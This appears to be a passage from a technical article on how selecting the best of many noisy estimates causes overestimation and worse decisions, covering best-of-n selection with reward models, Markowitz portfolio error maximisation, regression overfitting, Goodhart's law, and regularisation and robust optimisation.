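Ordinary random error can explain the disappointment but not the fall. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the average overestimate of the winner as √(V(1 − λ)) times the expected maximum of n standard normal values, where V is the variance of the errors in the scores and λ is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real quality. If quality and error are independent and normal, each with variance one, then λ is one half, and half of any rise in the winning score is real, however large n becomes.

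Suppose the reward model also has a systematic fault. One response in a thousand contains something that the model wrongly rewards, so that response scores 8 although its quality is −3. The table compares the average winner with and without the fault.

| Responses | Score, random error only | Quality, random error only | Score, with the fault | Quality, with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.58 | 1.18 |
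| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.97 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 6.74 | −1.05 |

With 16 responses the fault hardly matters, because a faulty response is rarely among them. With 1,000, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is faulty, and whenever that happens a faulty response is chosen. More search then makes the decision worse, which is hard to notice because the score keeps rising.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n selection with a well-chosen n can be as good as any method under strong conditions. It also proves that with a large n, best-of-n can pick responses that score highly because of errors in the reward. The paper introduces a selection method that is deliberately pessimistic about uncertain rewards, and proves that its performance doesn't decline as n grows.

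Averaging several independent scores from one reward model reduces random error but not systematic faults. A model with the fault above would give the same bad response an 8 every time. Adding other reward models helps only to the extent that their faults differ. Arbuzov calculates that if the biases of twelve evaluators have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their scores reduces random error to 29% of a single evaluator's, but reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would.

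## What is error maximisation in finance?

Markowitz's mean-variance model of 1952 treats investing as a trade-off between expected return and risk, with risk measured by the variance of the portfolio's return. Suppose there are N assets. Let μ be the list of their expected returns above the riskless rate, Σ the covariance matrix of their returns, and w the fraction of wealth the investor puts into each. The investor maximises

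wᵀμ − (γ/2) wᵀΣw

where γ measures aversion to risk. At the best portfolio the slope is zero, so γΣw = μ, and therefore

w = (1/γ) Σ⁻¹μ

Only the total amount invested depends on γ. The proportions are the same for everyone, and Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)*, notes that they also give the highest Sharpe ratio. This ratio is expected return above the riskless rate divided by volatility (the standard deviation of returns). An investor who cares only about risk instead chooses the minimum-variance portfolio, whose weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹**1**, where **1** is a column of ones.

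Investors don't know μ and Σ, so they usually substitute the averages and covariances of past returns. Hu (2026), in *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, shows that this is exactly SAA. The variance of a return is its smallest average squared distance from a constant t, so the investor can choose t along with the weights and minimise an ordinary average over the past months. Hu also shows that, although the model uses only means and covariances, the accuracy of the estimated minimum variance depends on the fourth moments of returns, which extreme months dominate.

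### Two assets that move together

The trouble comes from the inverse, Σ⁻¹. Suppose two assets have the same volatility and a correlation of ρ, and the investor's weights add up to one. The difference between the two weights is then

w₁ − w₂ = (μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂) × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

If the assets are nearly identical, 1 − ρ is close to zero, so a small difference in estimated returns produces a very large bet on one asset against the other.

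For example, suppose both assets have a true expected return of 6 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent. The best portfolio splits the money equally between them. The investor knows the covariances but estimates the returns at 6.5 and 5.5 per cent.

| Correlation | Weights chosen | Forecast return | True return | Volatility | Lowest possible volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54%, 46% | 6.0% | 6% | 14.2% | 14.1% |
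| 0.5 | 62.5%, 37.5% | 6.1% | 6% | 17.5% | 17.3% |
| 0.9 | 129%, −29% | 6.8% | 6% | 20.7% | 19.5% |
| 0.99 | 879%, −779% | 14.3% | 6% | 30.8% | 19.9% |

A negative weight means selling the asset short. In the last row, the investor expects a Sharpe ratio of 0.46 but gets only 0.19, which is less than the 0.30 from splitting the money equally. At a correlation of 0.9, the weights look absurd, but the portfolio is only slightly riskier than the best one.

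### Michaud's argument and the reply

Michaud suggested that many practitioners ignored optimisers, despite their theoretical appeal, partly because optimisers tend to magnify input errors. An optimiser treats its inputs as exact, so it puts most money into assets whose returns happen to be overestimated and whose risks happen to be underestimated. SAA also favours options that estimation error makes look better when it chooses among distinct options, but in a portfolio the amount invested also grows with the error. Michaud concluded that unconstrained optimisation can do worse than weighting all assets equally. He still thought optimisation was better than many ad hoc methods at using information and meeting clients' constraints, and suggested adjusting the inputs and adding sensible limits.

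Kritzman replied in 2006 that error maximisation was largely hype. He argued that if two assets are close substitutes, mistakes in the weights hardly change how the portfolio behaves, and if they are very different, small input errors hardly change the weights. Likewise, the practitioners' book chapter *Error Maximization* accepts that optimisers put too much into assets whose estimates are too favourable, but lists the claim that optimisers are extremely sensitive to input errors as a fallacy.

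*Fragility of Minimum-Variance Portfolios* (Ovalle, Laird and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what Kritzman had in mind. Two assets have volatilities of 0.99 and 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and the investor can't sell short. The minimum-variance portfolio holds only the first asset. If the investor's estimates swap the two volatilities, an error of about 1 per cent in each, the portfolio holds only the second. In a simulation with 63 days of data and daily rebalancing, average turnover was about 14 per cent a day. But holding the wrong asset raises volatility by only about 1 per cent, so apart from trading costs this instability does little damage. The argument is weaker when short sales are allowed, because nothing then limits the size of the positions.

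Michaud (2019), in a comment on Kritzman's article, tested Kritzman's example of eight countries' stock markets. He treated Kritzman's inputs as the true values, simulated many 60-month return histories from them, and optimised a portfolio on each. The optimised portfolios had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.30, compared with 0.35 for equal weights and a best possible ratio of 0.37. In Kritzman's other example, with four very different assets, optimised portfolios and equal weights did about equally well. Michaud runs a firm that offers a rival optimiser, but his calculation is easy to repeat. It counts against Kritzman when the assets are similar, although 60 months is a short history.

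### How far the minimum-variance forecast is off

The minimum-variance portfolio doesn't use expected returns, so it isolates the effect of estimating covariances. Let V be the true lowest variance, and suppose the investor has T independent days of normally distributed returns, knows the means, and can sell short. Then

average sample variance = V (T − N + 1)/T

average realised variance = V (T − 1)/(T − N)

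With 100 assets and 250 days (about a year of trading), the sample variance averages 0.60V and the realised variance 1.66V. Realised variance is about 2.75 times the forecast, and volatility about 1.66 times. Both averages come from the least-squares formulas for N − 1 predictors, because the weights must add up to one, so only N − 1 of them are free.

If the investor also estimates the means, the factors become (T − N)/(T − 1) and (T − 2)/(T − N − 1), which still round to 0.60 and 1.66. The first agrees with the exact result in *High-dimensionality effects in the Markowitz problem and other quadratic programs* (El Karoui, 2010). The second follows from the method that *The Distribution of the Sample Minimum-Variance Frontier* (Kan and Smith, 2007) uses for portfolios with a target return.

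El Karoui attributes the low forecast to the spread of the sample covariance matrix. Suppose 100 assets are uncorrelated and each has a variance of one. Any combination whose squared weights add up to one also has a variance of one. But with 250 days of data, the sample variances of these combinations range from about 0.14 to 2.66. The inverse covariance matrix gives the most weight to the combinations with the smallest sample variances, which here look safe entirely by chance.

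Adding assets can therefore make the forecast better and the portfolio worse. Suppose every asset has a volatility of 20 per cent and every pair a correlation of 0.3, and the investor has 250 days of data. (The volatilities below are square roots of average variances.)

| Assets | Forecast volatility | Lowest possible volatility | Realised volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.9% | 12.2% | 12.4% |
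| 50 | 10.0% | 11.2% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 8.6% | 11.1% | 14.3% |
| 200 | 5.0% | 11.0% | 24.6% |

With 200 assets, the investor expects a volatility less than half the lowest achievable, but the portfolio's actual volatility is more than twice that minimum. Equal weights are optimal in this example, so an investor who ignored the data and weighted all assets equally would do best.

Real returns are not normal, and their volatility changes over time. Basak, Jagannathan and Ma (2004), in *Assessing the Risk in Sample Minimum Risk Portfolios*, confirmed that the usual SAA ordering of forecast, minimum and realised cost doesn't depend on normal returns. They also used three years of daily data to build portfolios of the 200 largest US stocks that track the S&P 500 index. The gap between portfolio and index had a forecast volatility of 0.94 per cent a year and a realised volatility of 1.46 per cent.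 The formulas for normal returns predict a realised volatility of about 1.28 per cent, so they account for roughly two thirds of the underestimate. Heavy tails may explain part of the rest, since El Karoui found that the underestimate is larger in a class of heavy-tailed distributions.

When Basak and colleagues instead assumed that three common factors explained the stocks' correlations, the forecast was 1.64 per cent and the outcome was 1.93 per cent. This forecast was much more accurate, but the portfolio tracked the index less closely.

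An error in the covariance matrix can also leave the decision untouched. Fonseca (2026), in *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio*, gives an exact formula for the excess variance of a portfolio ŵ over the minimum-variance portfolio w:

excess variance = (ŵ − w)ᵀΣ(ŵ − w)

If every estimated variance and covariance is half its true value, the weights are still correct and the excess is zero, but the forecast variance is half the portfolio's true variance.

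### Errors in expected returns

In *The Effect of Errors in Means, Variances, and Covariances* (1993), Chopra and Ziemba compared the harm from different kinds of error. According to Uberti's summary in *Measuring the risk or reducing it, that is the question* (2026), they found that errors in expected returns were about ten times as damaging as errors in variances and twenty times as damaging as errors in covariances.

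These ratios compare errors of the same proportional size, but in practice the proportional errors in means are also much larger than those in variances. Suppose an asset has an expected return of 6 per cent a year above the riskless rate and a volatility of 20 per cent. After 20 years of monthly records, the standard error of its average return is about 4.5 percentage points, or three quarters of the expected 6 per cent. The standard error of its variance is only about 9 per cent of the true variance. Daily records would improve the estimate of the variance but not that of the mean, which depends on the number of years covered.

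However, the ratios vary. Errors in risk matter more for a more cautious investor, whose larger γ multiplies only the variance term. Covariance errors also matter more as the number of assets approaches the number of observations.

The cost of estimating the means has a simple formula if the investor knows the covariances. Call the quantity the investor maximises, wᵀμ − (γ/2)wᵀΣw, the risk-adjusted return. With T years of data, sampling errors in the means make the forecast risk-adjusted return too high, relative to the best achievable, by an average of

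N/(2γT)

and make the true one too low by the same amount. This is the equal split found earlier for smooth problems.

Correlation does not appear in this formula, which supports part of Kritzman's case. When two assets move together, the difference between their returns varies little, so we can estimate the average difference more precisely from historical data, and this offsets the larger bets. With a correlation of 0.99 in the two-asset example, 25 years of data would give an estimate of the difference in expected returns with a standard error of only 0.57 points. But there is no such offset if the expected returns come from an analyst's judgement, because the analyst's errors need not be smaller for similar assets.

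If the best achievable annual Sharpe ratio is S, the best risk-adjusted return is S²/(2γ), so the optimised portfolio beats holding cash on average only if S² exceeds N/T. With N = 25 assets and S = 0.5, T must be more than 100 years of data.

Kan and Smith derived a formula for how much of a targeted return an investor should expect to get. Their main example uses parameters from ten groups of US stocks, sorted by company size, between 1926 and 2004. Suppose an investor estimates means and covariances from monthly data, then chooses the least risky portfolio with a forecast return 1 percentage point above that of the minimum-variance portfolio. On average, the investor gets only about 0.2 points of that extra return with ten years of data, and 0.57 with fifty. Forecast Sharpe ratios are also unreliable. For ambitious targets, the 5th percentile of the forecasts was often higher than the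 95th percentile of the Sharpe ratios achieved.

### Do equal weights do better?

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 optimisation models with a portfolio that puts 1/N of the money into each of N assets. Across seven datasets, none of the models consistently beat equal weights on new data. For assets resembling US stocks, they calculated that ordinary mean-variance optimisation would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

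The formula for estimation cost gives a similar answer. If equal weights have a Sharpe ratio of S₀ and the investor holds the right amount of them, optimisation wins on average only if

T > N/(S² − S₀²)

With 25 assets, a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 for the best portfolio and 0.4 for the equally weighted one, this comes to 278 years, or about 3,300 months. No one has a record that long, and Broadie warns in *Computing Efficient Frontiers using Estimated Parameters* that expected returns and risks are more likely to have changed over a longer record.

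Equal weights are also often close to the best portfolio. Noguer i Alonso shows that a portfolio has the highest Sharpe ratio only if each asset's expected return is proportional to its covariance with that portfolio. Equal weights almost never satisfy this condition exactly, but the loss grows with the square of the departure, so a small departure causes very little loss.

Several researchers replied that the comparison was unfair to optimisation. In *In Defense of Optimization*, Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010) blamed implausible estimates of expected returns from short rolling windows, such as the last five years. They found that with longer histories, or even simple but plausible assumptions, optimised portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones. Their criticism of the inputs is fair, but it supports Michaud's main point, since it means an optimiser does well only when someone keeps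 bad estimates out of it.

Kan and Zhou (2007) showed that an investor who allows for estimation error should hold less of the optimised portfolio and combine it with cash and the minimum-variance portfolio. For example, with 25 assets, a best Sharpe ratio of 0.5, ten years of data and known covariances, the ordinary optimised portfolio has an average risk-adjusted return of −1.125/γ. Scaling every holding down to one eleventh of its size raises the average to +0.011/γ. Scaling does not change the Sharpe ratio, however, so beating equal weights on that measure requires mixing in other portfolios. The ideal mixture also depends on S, which the investor has to estimate.

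Most recent work takes the same approach. *On Reference-Regulated Multiperiod Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimization in High Dimensions* (Deng, Gao and Wang, 2026) penalises departures from a stable reference portfolio at each trading date. The penalty gave higher out-of-sample Sharpe ratios than unpenalised optimisation, both in simulations and on real data. Ovalle and colleagues reduced realised variance and turnover in simulations by weakening the influence of unstable correlations, but which of their methods worked best depended on whether the assets had similar volatilities. Uberti lists recent studies for and against optimisation and observes that its defenders often say its success depends on accurate forecasts.

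The case for optimisation is stronger when the aim is to control risk. Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, in *On Portfolio Optimization*, compared ways of forecasting the covariances of US stocks and found that optimisation helped to reduce risk. Ruling out short sales and shrinking the covariance matrix can help further. The equal-weights results are therefore good evidence against estimating expected returns from a few years of prices, but much weaker evidence against optimising a portfolio's risk.

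### Choosing among trading strategies

Investors also select whole strategies by backtesting, which means testing them on historical prices. A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its annual ratio measured over Y years has a standard error of about 1/√Y. With five years of data, the highest measured ratio among 100 independent worthless strategies will be 1.12 on average.

The deflated Sharpe ratio, proposed by Bailey and López de Prado in 2014, allows for this search. It calculates the Sharpe ratio expected from the best of K worthless strategies, then measures how confident the investor can be that the chosen strategy's true ratio is higher. It also adjusts for skewed returns and heavy tails. Suppose the best of 100 strategies shows a ratio of 1.5 over five years, with roughly normal returns. That ratio is 3.35 standard errors above zero, which would be very strong evidence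 for a strategy tested alone, but only 0.84 above the expected best of 100. The deflated ratio is therefore about 0.80.

A search of 100 worthless strategies would produce a best ratio of 1.5 or more only about 4 per cent of the time, so the figure above does not mean there is a 20 per cent chance that the result is luck. The deflated ratio is a stricter test of whether the strategy's true performance exceeds what the luckiest worthless one would typically show. Both calculations need an honest count of the strategies tried, with similar strategies counted as fewer than their actual number.

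Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017) examined 215 strategies marketed by investment banks and found that the median Sharpe ratio fell by 73 per cent between backtest and live trading. Wiecki and colleagues (2016) studied 888 strategies on the trading platform Quantopian and found that the backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5 per cent of the variation in later performance. Strategies that had been backtested more tended to fall further short of their backtested performance.

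Such decline can also occur without overfitting, because other investors may copy a successful strategy and remove the profit. McLean and Pontiff (2016) tried to separate the two causes for 97 published predictors of stock returns. Between the end of the original study's data and its publication, when few investors could have known of the finding, average returns were 26 per cent lower than in the original data. After publication they were 58 per cent lower than in the original data. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26 per cent as an upper limit on the effect of statistical bias, and attribute the further fall to investors who learned from the research.

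### Very large models of stock returns

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) reported results that seem to contradict all of this. They forecast the monthly return of the US stock market from 15 economic and market variables, which they expanded into as many as 12,000 random nonlinear predictors. Some forecasts used only 12 months of data. Their strategy put more money into the market when the forecast was higher, and its Sharpe ratio on new data tended to rise with the number of predictors.

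This is the second descent seen in machine learning, where a penalty or the minimum-norm solution keeps the weights small. It also depends on the difference between forecasting returns and choosing positions. If every forecast is ten times too large, the squared errors are huge, but the investor's positions are also ten times too large, so the Sharpe ratio is unchanged. A model can therefore predict returns very badly by the usual measure and still time the market profitably.

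In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, Nagel (2025) disputes this interpretation. With thousands of predictors and 12 months of data, the model's forecast is a weighted sum of those 12 monthly returns, which gives more weight to months when conditions were closer to the present. Economic variables change slowly, so recent months get the most weight. The model therefore follows momentum, buying after the market has risen. It also takes smaller positions when the variables are volatile.

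Such a strategy happened to do well in US history. To test whether the model had learned this from the data, Nagel applied it to artificial returns in which gains tended to be followed by losses. The model produced the same momentum strategy, which lost money. Kelly and Malamud defended their approach in *Understanding the Virtue of Complexity* (2025). Nagel's result weakens the 12-month backtest as evidence, because a fixed momentum rule with no fitted parameters could have earned similar profits, but it doesn't rule out gains from large models trained on much longer records.

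## Are these one effect under several names?

Kuhn and colleagues treat the optimizer's curse, overfitting and error maximisation as one effect that different communities have described. This is nearly right for the forecast, and in one case two fields use identical formulas. It is less accurate for the decision, because noise that does no harm to the choice in one problem can make it much worse in another.

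### A portfolio that is also a regression

Suppose an investor divides money among N assets with returns R₁, …, R_N, and the weights add up to one. Then w₁ = 1 − w₂ − … − w_N, so the portfolio's return is

w₁R₁ + … + w_N R_N = R₁ − w₂(R₁ − R₂) − … − w_N(R₁ − R_N)

The right-hand side is also the error in predicting R₁ from the N − 1 return differences, with w₂, …, w_N as the coefficients. Least squares chooses the coefficients with the smallest average squared error. If the investor knows the mean returns and has subtracted them, that average is the portfolio's sample variance. Least squares and variance minimisation are then the same problem, so they give the same weights, whichever asset comes first.

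For example, suppose two assets have known means of zero. Over three days the first returns 2, −1 and 1 per cent, and the second returns 0, 1 and 1 per cent. The differences are 2, −2 and 0, and regressing the first asset's returns on them gives a coefficient of 6/8, or 0.75. The minimum-variance portfolio therefore holds 75 per cent in the second asset and 25 per cent in the first. Its returns are 0.5, 0.5 and 1 per cent, which are also the three residuals of the regression.

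Kempf and Memmel (2006), in *Estimating the Global Minimum Variance Portfolio*, used this identity to find the exact distribution of the estimated weights. If the means are unknown, the regression needs an intercept, which equals the portfolio's expected return. Reh, Krüger and Liesenfeld (2020), in *Predicting the Global Minimum Variance Portfolio*, proved that no cost function can identify the right weights without involving the expected return.

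The least-squares formulas for training and test error carry over if the regression error is pure noise, unrelated to the predictors. At the minimum-variance portfolio it is. If the portfolio's return were correlated with R₁ − R₂, say, moving a little money between those two assets would lower the variance. With normally distributed returns, zero correlation implies independence. Let V be the lowest possible variance and T the number of days. Putting p = N − 1 and n = T into the regression formulas gives

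training error = V(1 − (N − 1)/T) = V(T − N + 1)/T

test error = V(1 + (N − 1)/(T − N)) = V(T − 1)/(T − N)

These are exactly the average sample variance and average realised variance of the minimum-variance portfolio. With 51 assets and 100 days of data, for example, the average realised variance is about four times the average sample variance. Test error is the same multiple of training error with 50 predictors and 100 records.

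Estimating the means uses up one more observation. *Dominating Estimators for the Global Minimum Variance Portfolio* (Frahm and Memmel, 2008) gives the average excess variance in that case as V(N − 1)/(T − N − 1). With N = 50 assets and T = 100 months of data, estimation error doubles the variance.

Regression theory also gives the spread of the forecasts. *Linear Statistical Inference for Global and Local Minimum Variance Portfolios* (Frahm, 2008) states that T times the sample variance, divided by V, follows a chi-squared distribution with T − N degrees of freedom. With 100 assets and 250 days, the forecast variance averages 0.60V with a standard deviation of 0.07V, and the chance that it reaches V is less than one in a million. This investor can therefore be practically certain that the forecast is too low, whereas a newsvendor with a single sample can't tell.

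The identity doesn't cover an investor who can't sell short, because the regression coefficients are then constrained and the two formulas no longer apply. Britten-Jones (1999) found that a similar regression, which predicts the constant 1 from the assets' returns, gives the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio. The formulas don't apply to it either, because the error in that regression depends on the predictors.

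Even so, the connection lets investors use tools made for regression. Moura, Santos and Torrent (2025), in *Variable selection for minimum-variance portfolios*, wrote a minimum-variance problem as a regression with 4,610 candidate predictors and used machine learning methods to select among them. On new data, their best portfolio had an annual volatility of 8.3 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent for portfolios based on three or five standard factors.

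### What each name refers to

Minimum-variance portfolio selection is a case of least squares, which is a case of SAA. SAA is a case of the optimizer's curse in which the estimates are sample averages. The basic inequality holds in each more general case, but some of the exact formulas no longer do. Mean-variance portfolio selection is also a case of the optimizer's curse if its inputs are unbiased, because the estimated risk-adjusted return of a fixed portfolio is a weighted sum of those inputs and so is unbiased too.

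Another name for the effect comes from Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In the mildest, regressional Goodhart, someone selects on a proxy that equals the goal plus noise, and so selects for the noise too. In Garrabrant's example, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person probably plays worse than the best player, who is 6′3″. Garrabrant lists the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse as examples of regressional Goodhart.

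| Name | What is chosen | What is estimated | Who selects | Forecast or decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample average approximation | Any decision, such as an order | Its average cost | The decision-maker | Names the method; both can be wrong |
| Optimizer's curse | One of several options | Each option's value | An analyst who sees every estimate | Forecast |
| Winner's curse in auctions | A winning bidder | The value of one item | The auction, by comparing bids | Both: the winner overestimates and may overpay |
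| Overfitting | A model's parameters | Its prediction error | A training procedure | Usually the decision, sometimes the train–test gap |
| Error maximisation | Portfolio weights | Returns and risks | A portfolio optimiser | Both |
| Regressional Goodhart | The option with the best proxy score | The goal, through the proxy | Anyone who selects on the proxy | Mainly the forecast |

The last column shows how people use the names, not which fault a particular problem has. In one of Smith and Winkler's own examples, more than half of the expected disappointment was value lost by choosing the wrong option.

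### When noise also spoils the choice

Garrabrant advises someone who faces only regressional Goodhart to keep choosing the option with the highest proxy score. The score will be too high, but the option should still be better on average than those with lower scores. This holds when the options are alike beforehand and their estimates have independent normal errors of the same size. It can fail when some estimates are noisier than others, and then the curse can be a reason to choose a different option.

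Suppose one option is worth 1 and the analyst knows this exactly. The others are worth 0, and their estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. With one such rival, the analyst picks the best option 84 per cent of the time. With ten rivals this falls to 18 per cent, and with twenty to 3 per cent, which is worse than picking at random. The simulation in *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* shows the same pattern. A trader chooses when to sell a share, using unbiased forecasts that are noisier for later dates. Beyond a certain point, looking at more dates lowers the trader's average profit, eventually below what a random choice would earn.

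Overfitting in regression has a similar cause. The sample loss of any fixed set of coefficients is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss, but the noise in comparing its loss with that of the true coefficients grows with the distance between the two sets. Some sets far from the truth can therefore have a very low sample loss.

Heavy-tailed errors can make the highest scores misleading even when every option has the same error distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a score equal to quality plus an independent error. With normal errors, a higher score always indicates higher quality on average. But if the error has a power-law tail heavier than that of quality, then among the top scores a higher score indicates lower quality on average.

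For example, suppose quality is normal with mean zero and variance one. If the error has the same distribution, options that score 10 have an average quality of 5. If the error instead follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is symmetric but has heavy tails, their average quality is about 0.4, and options that score 20 average only about 0.2. Such extreme scores almost always come from huge errors, so they are weak evidence of quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to errors that depend on the goal.

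Extremal Goodhart, another of Garrabrant's four kinds, occurs when the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8′11″ and needed leg braces to walk, so being that tall did not help him. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A reward model that gives high scores to one rare kind of bad response has an extremal fault.

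Garrabrant classifies many cases of overfitting as extremal Goodhart. That may be right for a model used far outside the conditions of its training data, but ordinary least squares can overfit badly even when new data come from the same distribution as the training data. This kind of overfitting is closer to regressional Goodhart with unequal noise.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant, argues that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law. If taller basketball players are still better on average at the top of the height range, height is as good a measure there as it was lower down. This is partly a dispute about words, but the objection has merit, because Goodhart described a relationship that breaks down when it is used for control, whereas the optimizer's curse occurs even when the relationship between estimate and value stays the same.

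### Strategy and lasting errors

Bidders in an auction react to one another, while an analyst's options stay the same however the analyst compares them. So although the average size of the largest error explains why a naive winner overestimates the item's value, it doesn't determine anyone's best bid.

The accounts also differ in the kinds of error they cover. The basic theorems for SAA and the optimizer's curse assume that each estimate is right on average. Michaud's complaint about portfolio optimisers covers input errors of any kind, including an analyst's habitual optimism about one industry. An optimiser will favour that industry just as it favours a share that had a lucky decade, but a longer record reduces only the error due to luck.

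### Arbuzov's model of noisy judges

Arbuzov has tried to put many of these patterns into a single model, in which each judge's score is the sum of true quality, a lasting bias and fresh noise. An organisation can average the scores, take the highest, accept everything above a threshold, or accept a fixed number from the top. It can also link several such stages.

Taking the highest score produces the winner's curse when several judges, such as bidders, score one item, and the optimizer's curse when one judge scores many items. If the items are equally good and the errors are of the same kind, the average overestimate is the same in both cases.

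In the same model, selection can also work against accuracy. Suppose one of ten bidders knows an item's exact value, and all ten bid their own estimates. The accurate bidder wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which has a 1 in 512 chance. Arbuzov relates this to school rankings. Of the fifty top-scoring schools in Pennsylvania, six were among the smallest 3 per cent, four times as many as expected from their share of all schools. A small school's average varies more by chance, so small schools are over-represented at both ends of a ranking.

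Separating bias from noise matters when the judges share a bias. In one of Arbuzov's calculations, a panel of AI judges ranks 20 equally good models. Each judge has a bias for or against each model, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single judge overstates the winner by 2.09 log-odds on average. Ten judges with independent biases reduce this to 0.66. If their biases have a correlation of 0.9, ten judges reduce it only to 1.07, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.89.

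Arbuzov applies the model to 31 reported patterns from seven fields, but compares its results with measured magnitudes for only one. In 2014 the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. Given the measured correlation between the committees' scores, the model implies that one committee would reject 48.1 per cent of the papers the other accepted. The actual figure was 49.5 per cent. This comparison doesn't test how well the model predicts the size of the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse, because the calculation involves averaging and a cut-off rather than taking the highest score.

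The model leaves out strategy and learning, and with normal errors it can't reproduce the eventual fall in quality under best-of-n selection. Arbuzov accepts that describing so many mechanisms with the same few parts shows only that the model is expressive, and "does not show that the model is right". This caution applies especially to the curses, because any model in which someone picks the highest of several unbiased, noisy estimates will produce an overestimate on average. Producing one is therefore hardly evidence for the rest of the model.

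## Do regularisation and robust optimisation help?

SAA fits noise because it minimises only the sample cost. Regularisation adds a penalty to that cost, usually one that grows as decisions become more extreme. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the sample cost with the worst expected cost over a set of distributions close to the sample. Either method can improve the forecast of a decision's cost without improving the decision, or the reverse.

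### How a penalty trades bias for variance

Suppose again that we want to predict a quantity with mean μ and variance σ² at the least squared error. SAA predicts the sample mean, m. Ridge regularisation adds λx² to the sample cost of predicting x, where λ is zero or more. The lowest point is then at cm, where c = 1/(1 + λ), so the penalty pulls the prediction towards zero. (Statisticians also read it as a prior belief that μ is near zero.) The average excess cost is

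c²σ²/n + (1 − c)²μ²

The first term is the variance of the prediction and the second is its squared bias. A small penalty lowers the variance in proportion to λ but adds bias only in proportion to λ², so a small enough penalty always helps on average. The best one is

λ = σ²/(nμ²)

The table uses 100 records and a standard deviation of 20, as in the earlier shrinkage example.

| λ | Prediction | Variance | Excess cost if μ = 2 | Excess cost if μ = 10 |
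|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SAA) | m | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.04 | 0.96m | 3.70 | 3.70 | 3.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.8m | 2.56 | 2.72 | 6.56 |
| 1 | 0.5m | 1 | 2 | 26 |
| 4 | 0.2m | 0.16 | 2.72 | 64.16 |

The best penalty depends on the mean, which the analyst doesn't know and is collecting data to estimate. If the mean is 2, the best penalty is 1, and if the mean is 10, it is 0.04.

The penalty also reduces optimism in the forecast if the analyst still uses the sample cost of the chosen prediction as the forecast. Average optimism is then 2cσ²/n, so a λ of 1 halves it from 8 to 4 whatever the mean is. When the mean is 10, this penalty therefore improves the forecast but makes the decision much worse.

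### Minimising the worst expected cost

A DRO decision solves

minimise over x: the largest value of E_Q[h(x, ξ)] over all distributions Q in a chosen set

Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea to Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Much recent work instead uses every distribution within a radius r of the sample, where a radius of zero gives SAA.

Two measures of the distance are common. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. An f-divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. A Wasserstein set can therefore include distributions that give probability to unrecorded demands, while the usual f-divergence set only reweights the recorded ones.

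For a small Wasserstein example, take two assets with average past returns of 7 and 5 per cent. The investor cares only about expected return and can't sell short, so SAA puts everything into the first asset. Now let each past pair of returns move, by r percentage points on average. The portfolio, with weights w₁ and w₂, suffers most if every pair moves straight against those weights. The worst expected return is then

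7w₁ + 5w₂ − r√(w₁² + w₂²)

Setting the slope to zero gives the best weights.

| Radius r | Weights | Average past return | Worst expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SAA) | 100%, 0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 100%, 0% | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 77%, 23% | 6.5% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 57%, 43% | 6.1% | −1.0% |

Up to a radius of 2, only the forecast changes. Beyond that, the investor starts to diversify, and the weights approach 50 per cent each as the radius grows.

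### Wasserstein sets and norm penalties

The square root in that formula is the Euclidean norm of the weights, so this DRO problem is SAA with a norm penalty. More generally, Kuhn and colleagues show that if a decision's cost changes by at most L for each unit of change in ξ, its worst expected cost is at most its sample cost plus rL. The worst expected cost equals this bound if the cost is convex in ξ and ξ can take any value.

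In regression, L is a norm of the coefficients. Suppose the model's cost is its absolute error and only the predictors can move. Moving a predictor by one unit then changes the error by at most the size of its coefficient, so DRO adds r times the norm of the coefficients to the average error. For squared errors, the natural choice is the type-2 Wasserstein distance, which averages squared distances and takes the root. The worst expected squared error is

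(root mean squared error + r × norm of the coefficients)²

With the Euclidean norm, the coefficients that minimise this also minimise a ridge objective for some λ, which depends on the data.

The newsvendor problem is an exception. For every order, an extra unit of demand can raise the cost by at most 3, so L is always 3. If demand has no upper limit, DRO adds 3r to the sample cost of every order, which does not change their ranking. With the records of 40, 50, 55, 60 and 90, the seller still orders 60 and the forecast becomes 25 + 3r. A radius of 5.67 would make the forecast correct, at 42, but the excess cost would still be 4.5. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes that DRO and SAA give the same decision in such problems, and suggests that this could explain why SAA does surprisingly well on them.

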